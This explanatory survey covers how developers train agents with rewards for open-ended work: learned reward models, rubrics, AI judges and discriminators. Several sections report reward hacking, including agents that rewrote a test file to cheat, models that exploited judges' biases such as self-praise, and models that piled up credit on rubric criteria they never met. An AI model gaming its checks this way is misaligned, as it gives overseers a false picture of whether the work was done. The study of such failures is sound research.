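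In experiments on small models, the method did better than the alternatives, though not always by much. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 31.1 when trained with the method, compared with 28.8 when trained with a reward model and 30.5 when trained to imitate ten times as many reference answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, so the method largely rewarded models for resembling GPT-4o-mini. This can help a small model, but developers of the strongest models would need better references than any existing model can write.

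Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditable-Choice Reframing Unlocks RL-Based Verification for Open-Ended Tasks*, change the task more radically, from writing an answer to choosing between two. The model sees a prompt and two answers in random order, one of which an existing dataset marks as better. It reasons about them, picks one, and gets a reward of 1 if it picks the better one. A program can check this choice exactly, but only because a person or another model has already judged the answers' quality. The model never practises writing an answer, so the method can work only if learning to judge answers helps a model to write them.

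There is some evidence that training on these choices helps. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on equal amounts of these choices and of ordinary prompts, for which a reward model scored the responses. The model's average over eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 32.70 to 38.69. Training with the reward model alone raised it to 36.28, so the choices account for only about 2.4 of the 6 points. More than half of those 2.4 points come from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, on which a language model grades the answers. The extra prompts can't explain the difference, because the average reached only 34.86 when the reward model scored responses to the same prompts without the choices.

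### The bet that the rest will follow

If agents trained on checkable tasks also became good at everything else, what the checks leave out would matter much less. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes this as the AI companies' big research bet. They expect that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce a general ability to solve problems.

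Patel sets out the case for the bet before arguing against it. An agent that works on a hard program for a long time has to plan, notice its own errors and try something else, and none of these skills is specific to programming. More computing power has already solved many problems in language processing that researchers once considered fundamental. Models do need enormous amounts of practice, but companies pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. The user needs the model to learn quickly within a session, and models have been getting better at that. If an agent could keep six months of work in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, it might learn a job as a new employee does, without further training. On this view, an agent could write the manager's third draft without having trained on market reports, because it would be good at noticing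 what she reacted to in the first two.

Patel objects that a checkable result is not enough. A domain must also be "grindable", meaning that many agents can attempt the same task in parallel from identical starting points. This corresponds roughly to the first two of Karpathy's three conditions, that an environment be resettable and efficient. Patel's main example is computer use. Checking whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website is easy, yet agents have improved at this much more slowly than at code and mathematics. Patel's explanation is partly that a thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. He accepts that there are other reasons, such as a shortage of good visual training data. Developers can build copies of websites, and Patel expects rapid progress once AI can write accurate copies by itself.

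Patel does not think this will work for building a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election. These efforts involve the outside world and may take months or years to succeed or fail. Nobody can rerun a trial a thousand times with one argument changed to find out which argument won it. A human lawyer can learn from a few dozen trials, but Patel says models trained with current methods need about a million times as much experience as people do.

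ThinkingBox simulates five businesses. Every attempt starts from identical records, so agents can practise refunds as often as they like. But the simulations are much simpler than real businesses: each has a database of only 72 to 231 rows, and none has competitors or a market.

Patel's argument explains why developers can't train an agent directly on building businesses. It does not refute the bet, which is that they won't have to. The disagreement is therefore about how far skills transfer, which Patel calls an open empirical question. His evidence on this is thin. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, and suggests that training on short tasks may likewise fail to prepare agents for long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, which was about the length of the text, not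 the kind of work. He proposes that agents keep learning from the work they do after release.

### Evidence on transfer

In a small but direct test, Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter model on different material and measured each on six mathematics benchmarks and five open-ended ones. They rewarded exact answers in mathematics and used the keyword and style checks to score responses to open-ended prompts.

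| Training | Mathematics average | Open-ended average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 mathematics problems | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| 10,000 open-ended prompts | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| 5,000 of each | 51.9 | 30.7 |

Mathematics training seems to transfer better than the paper suggests when it concludes that such training "generalizes poorly to open-ended tasks". Training on mathematics alone raised the open-ended average by 13.0 points, about 60% of the 21.5-point gain from open-ended training. Open-ended training transferred to mathematics about as well, with a gain of 3.7 points compared with 5.8 from mathematics training. The gain on open-ended tasks also wasn't a side effect of reinforcement learning itself, because training with random rewards raised the open-ended average only to 11.0.

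Some of the gain may be shallow, however, because the model had not yet learned to follow instructions. Practice on mathematics may have taught it little more than to answer the question and stop. The benchmarks also test single responses, not long projects, and language models grade several of them. The last row is the most useful for a developer, as it shows that replacing half of the mathematics problems with open-ended prompts did not lower the mathematics score and added 8 points on open-ended work. At least at this scale, relying on transfer from mathematics is a poor choice when some open-ended reward is available.

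Zhang and colleagues cite other evidence of positive transfer, from earlier work in which training on science and mathematics also made models better at following instructions. The evidence from General Agent, a project that generates tool-use tasks and selects them by how often a model solves them, is less clear. Brown presents it as a source of gains on other benchmarks, but according to the notes published with his talk, those gains came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example solutions. The project's reinforcement learning results cover only the reward during training. General Agent is therefore evidence that manufactured tasks are useful, but not that reinforcement learning on them generalises.

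The ThinkingBox results support the bet less than the headline figures suggest. Training made the model much more consistent, but the number of tasks it could solve at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446. The researchers call this pattern "sharpening". It may occur because training concentrates the model on approaches that already work and makes rarer ones disappear. PyTorchKR links it to an earlier paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, which found that models trained on verifiable rewards outperformed their base models when given a few attempts but solved fewer problems when given many.

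A difference of seven tasks could easily be chance. An agent that does the same job correctly every time is a real advance for a business, but if this kind of training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, it is unlikely to give the model abilities it lacks. The benchmark also did not test transfer to different work. The training code's documentation describes the benchmark as new tasks from the same kinds of workflow, although the blog post announcing the code described it as a different domain.

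A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, showed a similar pattern. After training, its success rate rose from 19.9% to 41.9% in retail, but only from 2.3% to 3.4% in consulting support. Li and colleagues selected training tasks that the model could already solve some of the time, so it probably had far more practice in retail. If so, learning to handle one company's requests did little to help the model handle another's, even though the tools and the reward worked the same way.

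#### Working with a partner

Practising alone also leaves out collaboration. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 32 models could share a task that most of them could handle alone, which was finding a path through a 6×6 maze. Two copies of a model each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The copies had to agree on every move, and nobody told them how to communicate. Another model extracted the agreed route from the conversation, and a program checked it against the maze.

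The score was (a − b) / a, where a is the length of the shortest path and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. A pair that stopped 2 steps from the goal in an 8-step maze would score 0.75. To separate the difficulty of collaborating from the difficulty of combining two maps, Davidson and colleagues also gave both half-maps to a single model. About a third of the models did worse with two half-maps than with one complete map, and nearly all did worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves.

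Many failures began with a misunderstanding that neither model noticed. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, the first gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The error wasn't obvious at first because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. The stronger model o3 opened by defining its coordinates, stating its starting position and asking for the missing squares, while GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols meant. When a stronger model wrote the first few messages and a weaker one took over, much of the gap between them disappeared.

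This is good evidence that being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee being able to solve it with someone else. It is weaker evidence about working with people, who might catch mix-ups over coordinates or cause more of them. The models tested are also at least a year old. The study did not compare models before and after training on checkable tasks, so it cannot show that such training causes the gap. In fact, reasoning models, which developers usually train heavily on checkable problems, tended to collaborate better than others.

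The maze also has a correct solution, so a developer could reward pairs of agents for solving it together. More training on checkable tasks may therefore be able to close the gap that Davidson and colleagues found. Practising with the manager is harder, because combining what she and the agent each know would not give a complete account of what she wants.

#### Training on the missing part directly

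Some developers already train directly for qualities that their checks miss. To improve coding style and communication, Cursor inserts a short hint at the point in a rollout where the model could have done better. For example, if the model tried to use a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools. The hint changes the probabilities of what the model would write next, and training moves the model towards those new probabilities even when the hint is absent.

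Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) applies reinforcement learning directly to open-ended work in finance, law, consulting and operations. The company started from GLM-5.3 Flash, a strong open model, and reports improvements on all six knowledge-work benchmarks it used, by 4.1 points on average. These gains are relative to the starting model, so they don't show whether the same amount of training on checkable tasks would have done as well. Paper Instruments argues that the quality of work such as a due diligence memo often depends on judgement and taste, and that developers therefore have to shape a reward for each task.

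## How can people's judgements be turned into a reward?

Developers ask people a limited number of questions, usually which of two outputs is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers. The reward model then scores every rollout, and training uses its scores as the reward. The manager who wanted a market report could not score every rollout herself, because training takes thousands of them and she does not have time to read that many reports. She would also find it easier to compare two reports than to score them consistently, since a report she gave 7 out of 10 on Monday might get a 6 on Friday.

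### From comparisons to a number

A reward model gives each output a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the loss

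L = −average of log P(the output the person chose is preferred)

Suppose the model scores one draft of the market report 1 point above another. If the manager prefers the higher-scoring draft, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If she prefers the other draft, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as large.

Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to all of them changes nothing. This is harmless because the training procedure subtracts a baseline from the reward. The formula also puts everyone's preferences on one scale, which is a more serious limitation. If half the raters want short reports and half want long ones, the best fit gives both kinds the same score, so the reward doesn't train the agent to suit either group.

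### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this method work for simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. While the agent practised, the software picked pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip, called a tie or said they could not tell. The reward model kept learning from these answers while the agent trained on the rewards it predicted. To allow for careless answers, the researchers assumed that people respond at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% above to 71%.

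Their best-known result is a one-legged simulated robot that learned to do backflips and land upright. Training it took 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. In most other experiments, contractors worked from a description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds per comparison. Robots trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as ones trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons, and in Qbert the agent trained by contractors never got past the first level.

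*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) estimated that a person had to review only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing cost $25. Comparing reports takes much longer. If the manager needed half an hour to read and compare two drafts, 900 comparisons would take her 450 hours.

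People also had to keep making comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and without new comparisons, people couldn't mark the endless rallies as bad.

### Marks of progress in a playhouse

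People can easily compare two clips of the same robot trying the same movement. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated playhouse, built at DeepMind, where people gave an agent any instructions they liked, such as to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. People found it hard to compare two five-minute sessions because the rooms, the conversation and the tasks could differ.

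The researchers instead asked raters to watch a single recording and mark the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. Raters made about 14 marks per session and 5.1 million in all. A positive mark between two moments counts as a preference for the later one, and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier one, so the Bradley–Terry formula still applies. The reward model learns a utility U for the session up to each moment, and the agent's reward at step t is the change in utility:

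rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ)

If picking up the tissue roll raises U by 1 and dropping it lowers U by 1, the agent gains nothing by doing both over and over.

The agent first learned to imitate people, because a random agent would have given raters nothing useful to judge. After further training on the learned reward, it succeeded in 89% of live sessions, a little over nine-tenths of the human rate. Abramson and colleagues also trained agents on programmed rewards for six scripted tasks, such as counting objects. These agents did well on the scripted tasks but poorly on instructions that people made up. This is evidence against the idea that practice on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones, although the agents were tiny by today's standards and there were only six tasks.

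Fresh feedback improved the results further. In DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), the success rate for building towers was 28% for the imitation agent, 57% after one round of feedback and training, and 72% after a second, compared with 61% for people. The two rounds used about 121,000 sessions, all for one kind of task.

Abramson and colleagues warn that marks may make an agent short-sighted, because raters judge what they can see at the time. An agent may avoid a step that people often mark as a mistake, even when the goal requires it. The manager might well have marked the thirty pages on market size as a mistake, but she found her real question by reading them.

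### Minecraft contests with human judges

The BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 let researchers try any method on tasks with no score. Teams built agents for four tasks in the video game Minecraft: finding a cave, making a beautiful waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, penning animals, and building a house in the style of a village. The teams received written descriptions and recordings of people doing the tasks. Human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the one that did better. TrueSkill, a rating system designed for games, turned these choices into scores.

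*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first-placed team, KAIROS, combined learned and hand-written parts. Its agent learned to navigate by imitation and to recognise scenes from about 82,000 labelled images, while scripts handled steps it could not learn. The runner-up used imitation alone. The third-placed team also trained a reward model, which picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time but did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out. The preference labels came from fixed rules, such as preferring any human clip to any agent's clip, which a model can follow without learning what makes a good waterfall.

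In 2022 the organisers gave teams a stronger starting model and specifically encouraged training on human feedback. The winner, GoUp, again relied heavily on scripts, together with detectors for things such as caves and animals. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give the average scores:

| Entry | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two human players | 2.43 and 2.17 |
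| GoUp (scripts and detectors) | 0.73 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (imitation and comparisons) | −0.36 |
| KABasalt (imitation and comparisons) | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

The scores are based on 3,049 judgements by 65 online workers, who had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and explain each choice. The organisers discarded another 417 answers as poor. Depending on the task, between 28% and 44% of the judgements were draws.

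The two teams that tried to learn a reward from comparisons did no better than plain imitation. The rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of training on one graphics processor, so this result is weak evidence of the method's potential. But it shows that when people know how to do part of a task, writing down how to do it can be a better use of their time than judging attempts.

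Learned agents have since improved, mostly without comparisons. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on 2,946 hours of Minecraft and then on recordings of the BASALT tasks. The video model predicts what a skilled player would see next, and a second model works out which keys and mouse movements would produce that view. The second model starts with no knowledge of the controls and learns from the effects of its own actions. After five hours of play, the system beat every earlier method they tested that did not use hand-written rules. It also made waterfalls, which they believe no purely learned agent had done before. However, they measured success by fixed criteria, so we can't tell from this result whether people would find the waterfalls beautiful.

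### What each kind of feedback tells the agent

| Feedback | What the agent can learn | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One complete way to do the task | Do the whole task, and do it well |
| Comparison | Which of two attempts is better, but not why | Look at both attempts |
| Correction | What to do in a situation the agent got into | Watch, and take over when it fails |
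| Edit | What to change in a particular output | Read the output and repair it |

A demonstration contains a lot of information but doesn't show which parts matter. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes an imitation agent that learned to walk up to waterfalls but did not usually make any, presumably because placing the water is a tiny fraction of what players do in the recordings. A comparison carries at most one bit of information if there are no ties, but it bears directly on quality. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons and beat imitation alone in seven of nine games.

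Corrections cover situations that are missing from good demonstrations because experts rarely get into them. In some playhouse sessions, a second person watched the agent, took over its avatar when it was failing and then handed back control. That person has to pay constant attention, which may be practical for a five-minute session but not for an agent that works overnight.

Edits are well suited to judging written work. If the manager cuts a draft from thirty pages to four, her version is an example to imitate, the two versions form a comparison, and the amount she changed indicates how far the draft was from what she wanted. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses ways of learning from all three signals. But people tend to fix what is easy. She might correct a clumsy sentence but leave a weak argument because fixing it would mean starting again, and training would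 then treat the argument as acceptable.

Some recent datasets also ask people to explain what is wrong. *HelpSteer3* (2025) pairs written feedback on a response with an edit based on that feedback, and uses these to train models to criticise responses, revise them, and tell good edits from bad ones. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) starts from passages that people disliked and improves them one at a time, so one annotated response yields several comparisons. Adding the intermediate versions helped only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. The test was small, with four people making 263 comparisons, but it suggests that making more comparisons from the same feedback does not replace collecting more feedback.

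### Why the learned reward stops tracking quality

Text suits comparisons well because a model can easily write two answers to the same prompt. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training. The paper mainly addresses what happens when such training goes too far, and it proposes treating the learned reward as uncertain instead of trusting a single estimate.

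Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model is optimised against a learned reward. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had the gold model label which of two answers was better, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

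The simplest form of optimisation they studied is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning it follows

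R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best of 6 answers has a gold score of about 0.8. The gold score peaks at 1.25 for the best of 1,400 answers and falls back to about 0.8 for the best of 24 million, although that last answer has the highest proxy score of the three.

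The fall in quality implies that the proxy's errors favour particular kinds of bad output, because random error alone would not cause it. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. An answer that the proxy puts 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average. The improvement is smaller than it looks, but choosing a higher proxy score never lowers expected quality. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes, for example, a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which is an error of the kind that favours bad output. Raters' own weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery, can enter the reward in the same way.

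An imperfect reward model does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount is inaccurate but harmless, because it still ranks the answers correctly. The problem can also occur without a reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for true quality.

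More comparisons help, but with steeply diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues saw little improvement over chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and better results beyond that, but found no clean law for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that training allows, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

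√min(log M, K)

Further optimisation helps only while K is smaller than log M. After that, the developer needs more comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. In experiments over that range, the formula fitted the peak scores very well, even with about a third of the labels randomly reversed. For the smallest reward model, though, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the exact curve remains uncertain. Aouad and colleagues also used a gold model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new model.

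The choice of comparisons therefore matters as well as their number. New comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour can expose errors that older ones missed, as in the second round of tower-building. Wang and colleagues cite research which found that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller gain.

### Joining demonstrations to an automatic check

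Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use human work to supply what an automatic check leaves out. Alongside the agent they train a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability that an output came from the human demonstrations and not from the agent. The reward is

R = V × D

where V is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's estimate. Suppose an agent makes four attempts to fix a bug. One passes its tests with a small, human-looking change (D = 0.8), one passes after rewriting the whole program (D = 0.1), and two fail. The rewards are 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.225. The rewrite therefore has an advantage of −0.125, and training makes it less likely even though it works. With tests alone, training would have favoured both working fixes equally.

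The discriminator keeps learning during training, which makes it harder to exploit than a fixed reward model. An ideal discriminator's estimate is

D = h / (h + a)

where h is how often people produce that kind of output and a is how often the agent does. In an experiment on story writing, more than half the stories from ordinary reinforcement learning had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. If tone were all the discriminator could see, an ominous story would score at most 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. As the agent wrote fewer of them, the score would rise again, so the agent would have no reason to avoid ominous stories altogether.

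Damani and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with tests alone, and the changes stayed close in size to human ones. In story writing, the share of stories that an AI judge preferred to human ones rose from 2% to 22%. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored slightly higher, but its stories were less varied and less like human writing. The check in story writing was an AI judge, so only the other two tasks combine demonstrations with a verifiable reward.

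The third task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the agent could cheat by rewriting the test file. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in more than 96% of attempts, compared with about 1% for those trained from the same starting model with the new method. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini rather than people, and a tenth of them contained cheating, so the method can tolerate some bad examples. Multiplying the two terms was important because, if the reward were V + D, a cheating solution caught by the discriminator would still earn 1 for passing the altered test.

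The discriminator can learn to rely on the wrong features. When it was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the agent's stories swung between long and short. Damani and colleagues had to give it summaries of plot, style and tone instead, so someone still had to decide which qualities mattered. They also used between 15,000 and 25,000 training examples per task and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Few companies have thousands of good market reports to learn from. Even with enough reports, the discriminator would reward a new one for resembling past ones, and the four-page case for waiting a year might not resemble any of them.

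## Can written criteria and AI judges stand in for a human grader?

A company with too few good reports to train on could still write down some of what it looks for in one. A list of such criteria, often with weights, is called a rubric. An AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output, can mark every rollout against the rubric, so nobody has to read them all. A rubric also has an advantage over a reward model trained on people's comparisons, because the manager can read it and object to it.

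### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the standard method. For each training prompt, a language model reads a good reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria that a new answer should meet. For a question about treating a patient with severe acidosis, one criterion is that the answer must recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. The model labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers give these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The judge then marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

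r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is its mark. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

Suppose a colleague of the manager writes a rubric for the market report before work starts, and the agent produces two versions. One is the four-page report that pleased the manager, which argues for waiting a year. The other is forty pages long, recommends entering the market without considering when, and contains an unsupported claim.

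| Criterion | Weight | Short report | Long report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether to enter the market | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains why two competitors left | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the market's size and growth | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Profiles the remaining competitors | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Includes a table of forecasts | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes no unsupported claims | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | 2.9 / 4.6 = 0.63 | 3.7 / 4.6 = 0.80 |

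The long report wins even though every mark is correct. If the rubric had another essential criterion, that the report consider whether to wait, the short report would win, 0.70 to 0.66. But the manager only discovered that timing mattered by reading the second draft, so her colleague could hardly have included that criterion. Even with it, the long report would score 0.82 and win if the judge overlooked the unsupported claim. A rubric reward can therefore be wrong because the rubric is incomplete or because the judge marks the report incorrectly.

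### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of scientific ones. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In the best version of the method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10 instead of using the formula. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 mark given without a rubric, this produced a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

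A smaller experiment helps to show where the gain came from. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
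| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone helped the judge about as much as a rubric alone, and the two together helped more than either. The model-written rubrics matched the human ones, but only when the model had a good answer to work from. For the market report, nobody has such an answer at the start. A single generic rubric did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, because it missed what each prompt required.

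HealthBench grades answers against rubrics, so it is a favourable test for a model trained on rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored well. Neither problem affects the gain on GPQA-Diamond, but that gain is much smaller.

### How models exploit judges and rubrics

Several of the same researchers later tested how well such gains hold up. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that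 all three frontier models rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini judging medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that stronger judges found unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward kept rising. With the stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both training judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a requirement, assumed things the answer never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one.

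A stronger judge did not solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

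Mahmoud and colleagues think the reason may be that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it might mislead or ramble. Adding more criteria that warn against mistakes may not be enough, since Gunjal and colleagues found that removing such criteria from their rubrics made no difference to the HealthBench score. They suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes to warn against.

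No people judged overall quality in this study, and the researchers trained each model only once. The AI judges' verdicts without the rubric could reflect the judges' own biases. But AI judges have tended to favour long answers, and that bias would not explain why these judges preferred the shorter ones.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a single bias in an AI judge to measure the harm it could do. The judge added 0.5 to the score of any answer with a certain feature, such as self-praise. A small model trained with an ordinary judge improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench. The same model trained with the judge that rewarded self-praise fell to 36.1, below its score before training.

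In a second set of tasks, the model took 116 steps to start exploiting a bias towards certain words and 478 to start exploiting a bias towards self-praise. The researchers link this difference to how often each feature already appeared in good answers. If good answers contain the favoured words, training reinforces the words along with the quality. This pattern is based on six runs, and in two others the model never found the bias. Real judges' biases are likely to be subtler than a bonus of 0.5, which would make them slower to exploit but harder to notice.

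### Rewriting the rubric during training

One way to deal with an incomplete rubric is to add criteria after seeing what the agent does. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that take dozens of steps. Its agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps in an environment called AppWorld.

The agent makes six rollouts of a task. A judge, GPT-5.4, first proposes criteria from the instructions, then reads each rollout and adds criteria for the sub-goals and mistakes it finds there. It merges the lists, marks every rollout and drops any criterion that all six passed. If a rollout passes p of the remaining criteria and fails f, its reward is

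R = (p − f) / (p + f)

so five passes and three failures give 0.25. Criteria that don't apply to a rollout don't count.

The judge also names the steps that led to each mark, which helps keep a pointless detour in a successful rollout from getting as much credit as the useful steps. Suppose a rollout has an advantage of +1 and two steps of equal length. All the criteria linked to the first step passed, but only a third of those linked to the second did. The method divides the advantage in proportion to these pass rates, so the first step gets +1.5 and the second +0.5, which keeps the average at +1. In a rollout with a negative advantage, the steps with the most failures get most of the negative advantage.

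AppWorld comes with real tests of whether the agent did the task, so Gandhi and colleagues could compare their method with training on the tests themselves:

| Reward used in training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 69.4% |
| Random rewards | 74.0% |
| AppWorld's own tests | 80.0% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% |
| Rubrics written during training | 82.1% |
| The same, with credit for individual steps | 85.3% |

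The judge's scores were a better reward than the test results, probably because a rubric can still separate six rollouts that all pass or all fail the tests. The fixed rubric soon lost this advantage because within about 25 steps the agent was passing around 95% of the criteria, which left little to learn from.

On a harder set of tasks, the full method solved 61.5%, compared with 60.5% for the fixed rubric and 59.9% for the tests. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. They also acknowledge that no human checked the criteria. The comparison was possible because AppWorld's tasks have correct outcomes. The experiment is good evidence that a judge can replace missing tests, but it doesn't show whether the judge would have produced a criterion such as timing.

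The judge is the most expensive part of the method. When the agent's own model did the judging, the cost fell from $1,607 to $316 and the agent still solved 81.1% of the tasks. But the cheaper judge was lenient. When it judged each criterion once, it accepted 30.4% of those GPT-5.4 had marked as failed, so Gandhi and colleagues counted a criterion as met only if the judge accepted it all three times it was asked.

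### Training a critic to find the flaw

Checking every criterion is expensive, and for some tasks nobody could list them all. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, start from the fact that an output meets all its criteria only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

all criteria met = min over c of R(c)

where R(c) is 1 if the output meets criterion c and 0 if it does not. They therefore train a second model, the critic, to name a single criterion that the output probably fails. An outside check then settles the matter. If the output does fail, the critic earns the reward, and otherwise the model that wrote the output earns it. As the writer stops making one kind of mistake, the critic has to look for another.

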